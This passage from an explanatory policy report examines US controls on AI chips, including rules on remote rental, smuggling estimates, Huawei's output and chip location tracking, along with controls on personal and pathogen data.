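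The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. Suppose a Norwegian operator has 2,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese developer, a total of 9.5 million TPP. If it later rents the same customer another 200, the total rises to 12.7 million. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator or reseller who knows of the restricted use also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

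BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already required a supplier to get a licence if a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, renting more than half of its computing power. This test can apply to a much smaller customer, since a company that rents 300 of a centre's 500 H100s uses only 4.7 million TPP but 60 per cent of the capacity. BIS has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Its earlier advice on cloud services gave many of them reason to think they were obeying the law, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

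### The presumption of knowledge

The new requirement applies only to a seller with "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in American export law includes awareness that such use is highly probable. Because this might encourage sellers not to ask, BIS expects them to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

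A chip seller must therefore look at its customer's customers, and sometimes one step further. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a company in Dubai rents chips from a data centre to train a model for a company in Beijing. Sellers must also warn buyers that they will need permission to use the chips for a restricted purpose later, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.

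The presumption gives the seller a reason to demand records that BIS itself could not easily collect from thousands of foreign data centres. It works best against careless sellers. A data centre can still provide false records, or a customer can hide its owner behind a chain of companies, and an honest seller may not be able to tell.

### Five more countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion to restricted users unusually high in these five countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now face such a requirement, including these five. BIS will consider how well each of the five enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States. It has also threatened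 to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

American companies and their subsidiaries do not need this licence. Instead, their suppliers must report the parties, the destination, and the type and number of chips to BIS each month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it cannot rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese developer, because the limit on rentals also applies to American operators.

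The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States. A chip installed in Virginia has not been exported, so the new control does not stop a Chinese company from renting it. There is a case for this omission, since American authorities can inspect a data centre or cut off a customer much more easily at home than in Malaysia. But it leaves the rule incomplete as a way to deny China computing power.

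### The exemption for recommender systems

A Chinese shopping site or video app can rent as many chips as it likes for a "commercial recommender system", as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. If it also generates new content, it loses the exemption.

BIS argues that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also spares some large social media and online retail companies, but it is hard to police. The same chips could rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and a report filed at the start of the contract would not show the change.

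### The 90-day window

Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 or face "future export restrictions". BIS issued further guidance on 1 December, setting the deadline for some operators at 17 February 2027 and confirming that it would review requests case by case, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026).

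AnJie Broad stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer, or which factors will decide a case. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the new licences would lift, or define "significant" for existing services, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million limit. An operator that wants to keep serving its other customers may find it safer to end its Chinese contracts in the meantime, so the rule could cut off some access before BIS refuses any applications.

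It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. Export law gives it authority over goods, software and technology. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended this authority to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Tying the licence to the hardware instead of the rental service makes the rule easier to defend, but WilmerHale doubts that the statute clearly supports every part of it. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change the text.

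### Chinese designs in foreign factories

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. The manufacturer may not know what the finished chip is for, particularly if the order comes through an intermediary. In January 2025 BIS therefore told manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips. They could overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS had approved the designer or a trusted packaging company attested that the finished chip was too small to be a powerful AI chip.

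The November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers from China, the five newly added countries and several dozen others. BIS must now generally have approved or authorised such a designer before a factory can treat its chip as unrestricted. The presumption is much like the one for data centres, in that a company that cannot establish who its customer is must assume the restrictions apply.

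### Tracking chips after the sale

Officials could rely less on customers' paperwork if a chip could prove where it is. The simplest method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 kilometres per millisecond

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't send it faster than light travels through the fibre. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may just be busy. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, or another chip closer to the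 server could reply in its place.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require sellers to equip export-controlled chips with a way to verify their location. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Chip tracking was still a Senate proposal in mid-November 2026, when ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) listed it among several bills on chips and China.

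Location checks are the closest to practical use, because some existing chips already have secure keys and the rest of the system is mostly software. In late 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that could show data-centre operators where their chips were. A voluntary system helps honest operators find stolen chips, but smugglers will leave it switched off. Location checks also don't help against the remote access that BIS tried to restrict in November 2026, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

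Other mechanisms would restrict what the chip does. In one design, the chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a government regularly renewed a digital licence. Another would let it exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could connect thousands of them for a large training run. The chip might also keep a protected record of its work that an inspector could use to check the size of a run without seeing the customer's data.

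These designs are less ready than location checks. Baker and colleagues studied how states could verify an agreement on AI and found that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. A chip's owner has it for years and can open it, alter its software or study its weaknesses in a laboratory. New chips would have to be designed to resist such attacks, and the millions already in use would remain unprotected.

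Remote shutdown adds a security risk, because anyone who obtained the manufacturer's keys might be able to disable data centres around the world. Nvidia has opposed built-in "kill switches" for this reason. Foreign customers may also not want to depend on chips that the US government can switch off, and could turn to Chinese suppliers. A location check is less likely to drive customers away, particularly if it reports only the country and not the building.

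## Have chip controls worked, and what have they cost?

Nobody knows what Chinese AI companies would have built with free access to American chips after October 2022. They have released strong models since then, but with more hardware they might have released better ones, released the same ones sooner, or done no better at all. The costs are also hard to measure, because Chinese chipmakers might have grown just as fast without the controls.

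Some evidence can still suggest whether the controls have an effect. If they make computing power scarce in China, buyers there should pay more for it than buyers elsewhere, settle for worse chips, and break the law or go abroad to get better ones. Developers should complain of shortages and release models later when they lose a source of chips. If the controls make little difference, there should be little demand for smuggled chips, and losing access to foreign chips should not delay developers' models.

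### How much compute China has

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or rent. He measured them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100. His total was about 2.8 million, and he was 90 per cent confident that the true figure lay between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

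| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips come mostly from company reports and Epoch AI's data. Zakaria produced the figures for smuggled and rented chips by simulation, giving each unknown quantity a range and sampling from those ranges many thousands of times. One criminal case raised his median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

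His total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Google alone holds around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. China's 14 per cent share doesn't by itself prove that the controls had an effect, because the country produces only roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. The make-up of the total is better evidence. Chinese companies rent more than a third of it abroad, and more than four-fifths of what they bought legally consists of chips that Nvidia and AMD weakened to meet the export rules.

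Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino reached the same total from the other direction, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He estimated that answering users' requests in China keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Assuming that chips used for this purpose are busy 55 per cent of the time, China needs 431,000 of them. He added 128,000 for training, then divided the sum by 20 per cent, his guess at how much of the country's whole stock is at work at any moment:

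(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

A guess of 10 per cent would give 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 431,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Dividing only the chips that are running, about 270,000 on average including training, by the same 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million. The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is therefore weaker support than it looks.

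Chinese official figures are lower than Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million chips inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a national total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal to about 790,000 H100s. Zakaria's estimate covers a later date and includes smuggled chips, which official statistics may leave out.

### What Chinese buyers pay

Prices suggest that computing power is scarce in China. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a slowed-down chip, before the US government restricted it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling. Those H20s had the arithmetic power of about 220,000 H100s, so the buyers paid around $80,000 for each H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI values an H100 at about $25,000. This comparison understates the H20's value for inference, but for training it was a very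 expensive way to buy computing power.

Smuggled chips also sell at a premium. One broker's chips, worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $103 million, and the price of another's rose from $180 million to $230 million. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so buyers there are probably paying extra mainly because the chips are hard to get into the country. Few would pay the premium if they could get equally good chips from Huawei.

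### Shortages and delays

Some Chinese developers have said that they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes him in arguing for chip controls in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). Developers might exaggerate a shortage to excuse weak results, though Corvino suspects that Chinese companies understate how much compute they use, because this makes them look efficient and attracts less attention from export officials.

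DeepSeek has also had trouble with Huawei's chips, the domestic alternative. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using them delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still produced most of its answers on Western hardware.

The most specific reports of delay come from a late November 2026 Reuters story, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It cited unnamed people familiar with two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so. One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The limit on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November, so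 it can hardly have caused the original delay, but the source expected it to push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it loses all access to computing power abroad, it expects to need 12 months or more between releases, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027. According to one source, the capacity available in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has looked for more computing power in Europe. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

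If Kimi K4 is late while American companies keep to their schedules, supporters of the controls will have some of their best evidence yet. They will still have to separate the effect of the limit on rented chips from that of the defences against distillation, which have slowed Moonshot too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that those defences mainly affect the later refinement of existing models, while the chip limit affects the large training runs behind new flagships. The limit should also affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than developers that train partly on Chinese hardware do.

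### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the compute Epoch thinks was in China. Lamberth and Scharre argue that chip controls can work despite some leaks, but their argument is much weaker at this scale, since 660,000 H100s would fill more than twenty clusters of 29,000 chips each. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, though, and Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of them.

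Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. It first used indictments and press reports to count chips that had reportedly been diverted from legitimate supply chains, and found almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it by assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade. The result was 530,000. For the second method, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

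The detection rate accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Its overall estimate also isn't fully independent of earlier ones. CNAS had put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria started from that figure, and Epoch AI used parts of the same model to count dealers.

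In the largest criminal case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million worth to China, though it alleges that most of the servers went there.

Customs records offer separate evidence on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Isabel Juniewicz writes in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

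### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Some of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or with buyers elsewhere. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

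Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It said in a statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and that there was "no evidence of any violations" (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*). Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion of chips (UA.News, *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*).

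Nvidia said it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed later imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If both accounts are right, a company can still buy a chipmaker's chips through others after the chipmaker stops selling to it.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, more than two years after American authorities began investigating the company. It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia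 scandal widens* points out that a listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting AI chips remotely was mostly legal until November 2026, so it was a gap in the controls more than a failure to enforce them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Zakaria estimates that it already supplies more than a third. Cloud companies don't publish how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and the four largest American ones wouldn't tell Zakaria when he asked.

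Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs, and Moonshot does train its models on rented chips. Zakaria doubts that they can, arguing that data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign sites. But the chips in a training run need to exchange data quickly only with each other.

The US government may have had reasons for leaving cloud access open. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that it let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing, preserved American companies' market share and gave the government leverage it could use later. It also let Chinese developers use some of the chips they could not import.

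### How close are Chinese models?

DeepSeek became the best-known test of the controls in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out just over four months earlier. Many people concluded that the controls had failed.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. The training run it reported took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. R1 therefore showed how much a skilled team could do with chips that the first version of the rules didn't block, but it was a poor test of the stricter rules that followed.

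More recent comparisons also show a small gap. The anonymous website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the best Chinese models 2.7 percentage points behind the best American ones, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The earlier range seems to cover several tests and the later figure only one, so they may not be comparable. The 2.7-point figure also predates any newer American models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap between open-weight models and the leading proprietary ones in July 2026. A difference in test scores can't be converted directly into months of lag.

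The controls may be working even if Chinese companies are only a short time behind, because without them those companies might have drawn level or taken the lead. Egan points out that following another developer is easier and cheaper than going first, particularly when the follower can learn from a published model or its outputs. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to match what another developer has already achieved.

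Chinese companies may also have built competitive models because restricted chips reached them despite the controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow to be exported to China. If he is right, those models don't show that developers can do well without the chips, and the remedy would be better enforcement. Stricter enforcement would achieve little if the companies had instead matched American models using far less computing power.

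Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. A developer can train one excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of users or to test many new ideas at once. Egan expects this to matter more over time, and in July 2025 she said the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen as the controls took hold. The narrow gap reported in 2026 does not support her prediction so far. Chan also expects the gap to widen in the near term, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If supporters count a wide gap as evidence that the controls work, they also have to count a narrow one as some evidence that they don't, and not only as a reason to make them stricter.

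### Lost sales and rare earths

American chip companies lose customers under the controls. The $18 billion of H20 sales gives a rough idea of the lost revenue, since that market disappeared almost overnight in April 2025. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so US controls don't account for all the lost sales. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also lists the cost of complying with the rules and the risk that American companies will permanently lose market share abroad.

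A blocked sale costs Nvidia little while chips are scarce, since it can sell to someone else. The Institute for Progress argues that sales to China can reduce the computing power available to others. It estimates that the capacity used to make an H200 for export could have made B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance. That argument depends on the current shortage. Once factories can meet demand, a blocked sale will mean lost revenue, and customers who have moved their software to Huawei's chips may not return.

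China can also retaliate by restricting its own exports. SemiAnalysis describes China's halt of rare earth mineral and magnet exports to the United States as part of the backlash against chip restrictions. American manufacturers need these materials for products such as electric motors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the retaliation was a response to the chip rules.

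### From Sunway to Huawei

The controls may also encourage China to build an industry that eventually makes them useless. Flynn based this argument on the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer of 2016, and Huawei is now the main test. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s.

Huawei's output for 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asking why China can't simply use four or ten times as many chips. To match Nvidia's output with chips of the average power it produces in 2026, Huawei would need about 39 million of them, or 26 times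 as many as it can make.

Huawei's chip production is limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory, and the company still depends on foreign supplies of it. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use stockpiled Samsung memory or smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust the stockpile this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

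Huawei's 2026 production would nearly equal Zakaria's estimate of all the Chinese-made AI chips sold so far. Other Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950s in 2027, and Alibaba hopes its own chips will soften the effect of the new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

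Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. The government set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and Egan puts its spending at close to $100 billion. Chinese chips were also catching up before the AI chip controls began. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 and three times as fast at the time of writing. In a later study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead is almost sevenfold and will reach 17.5-fold in 2027. The two studies may not measure speed at the same precision, however.

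Given this history, the controls probably did not create China's chip industry, but they may have helped it. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sent customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory kept Huawei from making enough chips for them. The worst combination, and the one Flynn had feared, would be to relax the equipment controls but keep the chip controls, because Huawei would still have those customers and could more easily supply them.

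### Controls as bargaining chips

The US government has repeatedly loosened and tightened the controls as its relations with China changed. It dropped the H20 restriction after about three months, and in December 2025 it said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. In November 2026 it restricted rented chips just as President Trump was leaving for China to meet Xi Jinping.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that policy reversals leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan, though the controls depend on their companies. It also argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread and developers can improve models through better methods. Its examples are DeepSeek and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that surprised American officials.

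The examples prove less than Chatham House suggests. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, and being able to make an advanced phone doesn't imply being able to make millions of AI chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and recommends adding other measures, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. The criticism of the reversals is stronger, because a Chinese company that expects Washington to change its policy has reason to invest in domestic chips even while American ones are available, and to stock up on American chips whenever it can.

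Supporters mostly respond that the government should stop trading the controls away. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. On this view, the H200 decision gave China access to chips it could not make itself. The American Action Forum makes a more modest case. Western restrictions on technology exports during the Cold War delayed the other side without stopping it, and the Forum argues that policymakers should expect the same result from the chip controls.

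Using the controls in negotiations can still make sense if the US government wants something, such as a supply of rare earths, more than it wants to deny China chips. But the chips are worth something as a concession only if Beijing wants them, and its restrictions on the H20 after July 2025 suggest that it sometimes prefers to protect its own chipmakers. Chinese companies seem keener, and had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. If both governments approved all those orders, the chips would increase China's compute by about 70 per cent, based on Zakaria's estimate of the total. The increase would be three times the compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

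## Can a state control data?

A state can withhold data from a rival only if nobody has published them. That rules out most of what language models learn from, which is public web text such as news articles, forum posts and computer code. A website owner can sue over copyright or block the programs that collect text. But Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has given away copies of billions of web pages for years, and no government can get them all back.

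Personal records, such as medical files and phone locations, are mostly unpublished. Hospitals, banks and app companies hold them, and a state can forbid their sale by law. But some are already on the market. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) cites journalists who obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. With these, the journalists could follow the movements of tens of thousands of military and security officials.

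AI companies also pay doctors, programmers and mathematicians to write training tasks, with answers or marking schemes, for their models. The tasks are expensive, so the companies and their suppliers keep them secret. A government could restrict sales of these tasks by regulating the suppliers.

Some hazardous scientific data are already public. Anyone can download the genomes of many viruses that infect people. But scientists have not yet made many of the measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, so governments can still decide who will see those results.

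### The American rule on bulk personal data

The Justice Department's rule took effect on 8 April 2025. It limits deals that would give China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to bulk data on Americans. It also applies to most residents of those countries, and to foreign companies that are based there or at least half owned by their governments or companies. The threshold for "bulk" depends on the type of data, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*, a fact sheet:

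| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Social security numbers and certain other identifiers | 100,000 people |

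The thresholds apply to the total over 12 months, so a seller can't avoid them by splitting a sale into small batches. They also apply if the seller removes names or encrypts the data. If a dataset contains several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. There is no minimum for data that a seller markets as being about government employees, or for locations around listed government sites.

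An American company may not sell bulk personal data to a buyer from the six countries, or give such a buyer access to bulk genomic and related biological data under any kind of contract. Other deals can go ahead if the American company meets federal security requirements, such as encryption and access controls. These restricted deals include contracts with suppliers and employees, and investments that give the investor more than a passive role.

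For example, an American hospital group could hire a Chinese company to manage 20,000 patient records if it met the security requirements, but it could not sell the company those records. It also could not hire a Chinese laboratory to read 150 patients' genomes unless an exemption applied, such as the one for data that regulators need to approve a drug.

An American broker that sells to a buyer elsewhere, say in France, must make the buyer promise in the contract not to pass the data on to the six countries. To pass on a controlled chip, the French buyer would need an American licence. The weaker safeguard for data is a problem because one dishonest buyer can pass on the whole dataset and still keep a copy.

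The rule excludes lawfully public data and data that do not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. It therefore does not restrict sales of public web text, expert-made training tasks or measurements of viruses.

### China's rules on data leaving the country

China regulates data exports to every country. Under its Data Security Law of 2021, companies need a government security assessment before they send any amount of "important data" abroad. This category covers information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health.

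The Cyberspace Administration of China relaxed the requirements for exporting personal data in March 2024. Most companies now need an assessment only if they export ordinary personal data on at least a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive data, such as medical records, on at least 10,000. Below those levels they can usually file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certificate. They need neither if they export ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

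The American rule does not stop a company from sending a million customer records to Germany, whereas a Chinese company would first need its government's approval. The American rule does, however, ban the sale of bulk data to the six countries without a special licence.

Both governments wrote these rules mainly for privacy and security. The Justice Department lists blackmail, espionage and the tracking of soldiers among its concerns, and describes AI mostly as a tool that would help a foreign government exploit the data. It also quotes a congressional report that accused China's ruling party of collecting data on Americans "to advance its AI goals".

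It is unknown whether either set of rules has slowed the training of any AI model. The rules probably matter little to developers of language models, who can still use public text from both countries. They could hinder developers of medical AI more, because hospitals do not publish patient records, but a Chinese developer can seek records from Chinese hospitals instead.

China may still gain from being less open with its data than other countries. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology objects in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* that China uses public biological data from around the world while closing off its own. The United States could respond by closing its databases too, but this would make research harder for Americans and their allies, and China would keep whatever it has already copied.

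### Tiered access to dangerous biological data

Data controls may be most useful for biological models, because some of them, like AlphaFold 2, need a lot of data but take too little compute to train for a compute limit to work well. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies expect the need for large amounts of data to continue.

In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development. They were attending a conference to mark 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had discussed safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, followed this up with a scheme of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

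| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of how animal viruses move between species or escape detection | Users must also prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Officials approve each use |
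| BDL-4 | Similar measurements for variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Officials screen users in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading them. Medical researchers in England already do this with patient records through a system called OpenSAFELY. The programs run on isolated computers, and the results leave only after a check. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would also stay inside the system. Existing systems of this kind have not handled large AI training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one that can.

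An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal it. Bloomfield and colleagues include these protections because the committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide, and applicants have found some decisions arbitrary.

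The controls would apply only to newly created data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science* by Bloomfield and his co-authors, again argues for keeping almost all biological data open. The introduction to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the share to be restricted at about 1 per cent. Pannu is worried about specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

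Some evidence that these data matter comes from Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model was poor at predicting how genetic changes would affect viruses that infect people. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained it further on sequences from such viruses, and its predictions improved. But a developer achieves little by leaving data out if others can download both the model and the missing data.

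The experiment also tested only genetic sequences, which are in BDL-1 and many of which are already public. The strictest levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of a virus's behaviour are especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the scheme if models could learn enough from sequences.

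Critics worry more about the harm to science. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for preventing and responding to epidemics. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises the same concern about the early days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone would first have to recognise the outbreak, and in its first weeks researchers may not know how serious it is.

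Tiered access could also have some benefits for science. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data are scattered across incompatible systems. Common access rules might encourage owners to standardise their data.

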